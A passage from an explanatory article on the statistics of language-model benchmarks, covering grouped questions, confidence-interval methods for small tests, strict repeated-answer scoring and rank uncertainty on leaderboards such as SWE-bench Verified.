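The exact values depend on how difficulty varies, but a 30-question test is clearly unsuitable for confirming gains of a few points.

Large tests can have a related weakness if their questions come in groups. A reading test may have many questions about one passage, just as a sensor dataset may have many windows from one person. Miller found that the correct standard error, which allows for the groups, was about three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test. It was 1.9 times the ordinary one on MGSM, which has 250 problems, each in ten languages.

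Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, directly measured the effect of drawing many questions from few sources. The study used school mathematics problems generated from templates, where variants of a template differ in details such as names and numbers. When each draw had 100 problems from 100 templates, scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten variants from each of ten templates, the standard deviation rose to 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. The effect depends on how similar the grouped questions are. Programming tasks from the same software project had much less in common than variants of a template, and 40 tasks from two projects gave about as precise a score as 26 tasks chosen at random.

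Ignoring how questions are grouped can also make a ranking look more certain than it is. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) ranked 15 models on MMLU, a test of 57 school and professional subjects. The ranks were clearly separate when they treated every answer as independent, but overlapped when they used subjects as the units to allow for new subjects. Three models could then have ranked fourth.

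### Where the usual interval breaks down

The usual 95% interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of large samples approximately follow a normal distribution. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that many tests have too few questions for this approximation. They recommend either the Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions, or a Bayesian interval. The Bayesian method initially treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After S correct answers out of N, the possible accuracies follow a Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S) distribution, and the interval covers its middle 95%.

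For 30 independent questions with one answer each, the three methods give:

| Correct answers | Usual interval | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 32% to 68% | 33% to 67% | 33% to 67% |
| 29 | 90% to 103% | 83% to 99% | 83% to 99% |
| 30 | 100% to 100% | 89% to 100% | 89% to 100% |

The choice of interval hardly matters for a model that gets half the questions right, but when a model gets nearly all of them right, as many current models do on AIME, the usual interval can extend above 100% or have zero width.

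Bowyer and colleagues checked the methods on simulated tests with known accuracies. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, while the Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% even on much smaller tests. The simulation favoured the Bayesian method somewhat, because it drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. With other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally did at least as well as the usual ones.

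At 100 questions, the shortfall of 2.5 percentage points is small compared with the effect of ignoring groups in Qiu's experiment. But the objection also applies to Miller's remedies. In simulations with few questions, intervals based on clustered standard errors and the usual paired intervals were also too narrow, and a Bayesian model of the groups did better. Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for tests with thousands of questions but give no exact cutoff, because it depends on the data.

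### Right once or right every time

Averaging repeated answers gives a steadier estimate of accuracy, but it does not show how often a model fails on something it can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured such failures with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each of 18 models answered every question six times.

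The strictest score is the probability that a model answers all four variants correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total. If a model makes only one mistake in a family, getting one variant right in five of its six tries, its score for that family falls to a third, because only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four of those tries contain no mistake.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% on the strict score. The leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, fell from 97.8% to 92.4%. If its mistakes had been spread at random, its strict score would have been 0.978¹⁶, or 70%. It did better because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions it got wrong nearly every time.

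The strict score also separates models more widely. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind the leader on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the strict score. But the margins of error also grow, from about ±2 points to between ±4 and ±8 for these two models, so models with similar scores remain hard to rank. Kelly and colleagues calculated most of their intervals by resampling whole families of related questions, as Miller's argument requires. They used Wilson intervals for a score on which most models reached 100%.

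The researchers kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had answered wrongly, so trick questions are more common in the test than in everyday use. These percentages therefore don't estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general.

### Thirteen entries in the leading group

The top entries on a leaderboard can be nearly tied even when the benchmark has hundreds of questions. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined the February 2026 leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real software problems. They repeatedly drew 268 of the tasks at random, with replacement, and re-ranked all 173 entries each time. They then grouped neighbouring entries whose ranges of likely ranks overlapped.

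The leading group had 13 entries. Two entries shared first place with 79.2%, but either could plausibly have ranked anywhere from first to sixth. The group grew to 29 entries when the rank ranges covered 99% of the draws instead of 80%. Drawing 268 tasks instead of 500 makes the ranks vary more than they would on a new test of full size, so 13 may be somewhat too many. Entries in the same group aren't necessarily equally good.

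Shorter tests often left a larger share of models too close to rank. The leading group included 19 of 81 models on one 50-task test and 5 of 7 on another. But a test with 114 tasks had a single clear leader, so the gaps between models matter as well as the number of questions. By combining several mathematics competitions, *MathArena* (2025) could tell most models apart, although its top three were within one percentage point of each other.

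### More questions do not act like more training data

A large enough test would rank trained language models correctly, because adding questions reduces the effect of chance without changing which model is better. Suppose one model solves 60% of a certain kind of problem and another solves 55%, and their mistakes are independent. On tests with 30 questions, the worse model would score higher about 30% of the time and tie about 10% of the time. It would score higher on about 10% of tests with 300 questions and almost none with 3,000.

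Sensor benchmarks that test on few people also have this problem, but a small training set causes a different one. In the invented example with crossing learning curves, the simple model did better when both models were trained on nine people. Testing those two models on thousands of new people would make that result more certain, but it would not show that the flexible model does better after training on a hundred people, because the ranking depends on the size of the training set.

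Claims about how to train language models can rest on both too few test questions and too few trained models. Testing on more contest questions could establish how much better DeepScaleR is than the model it started from, but researchers would have to train more models to learn whether the same training method would still help with a different starting model or a different amount of training data.
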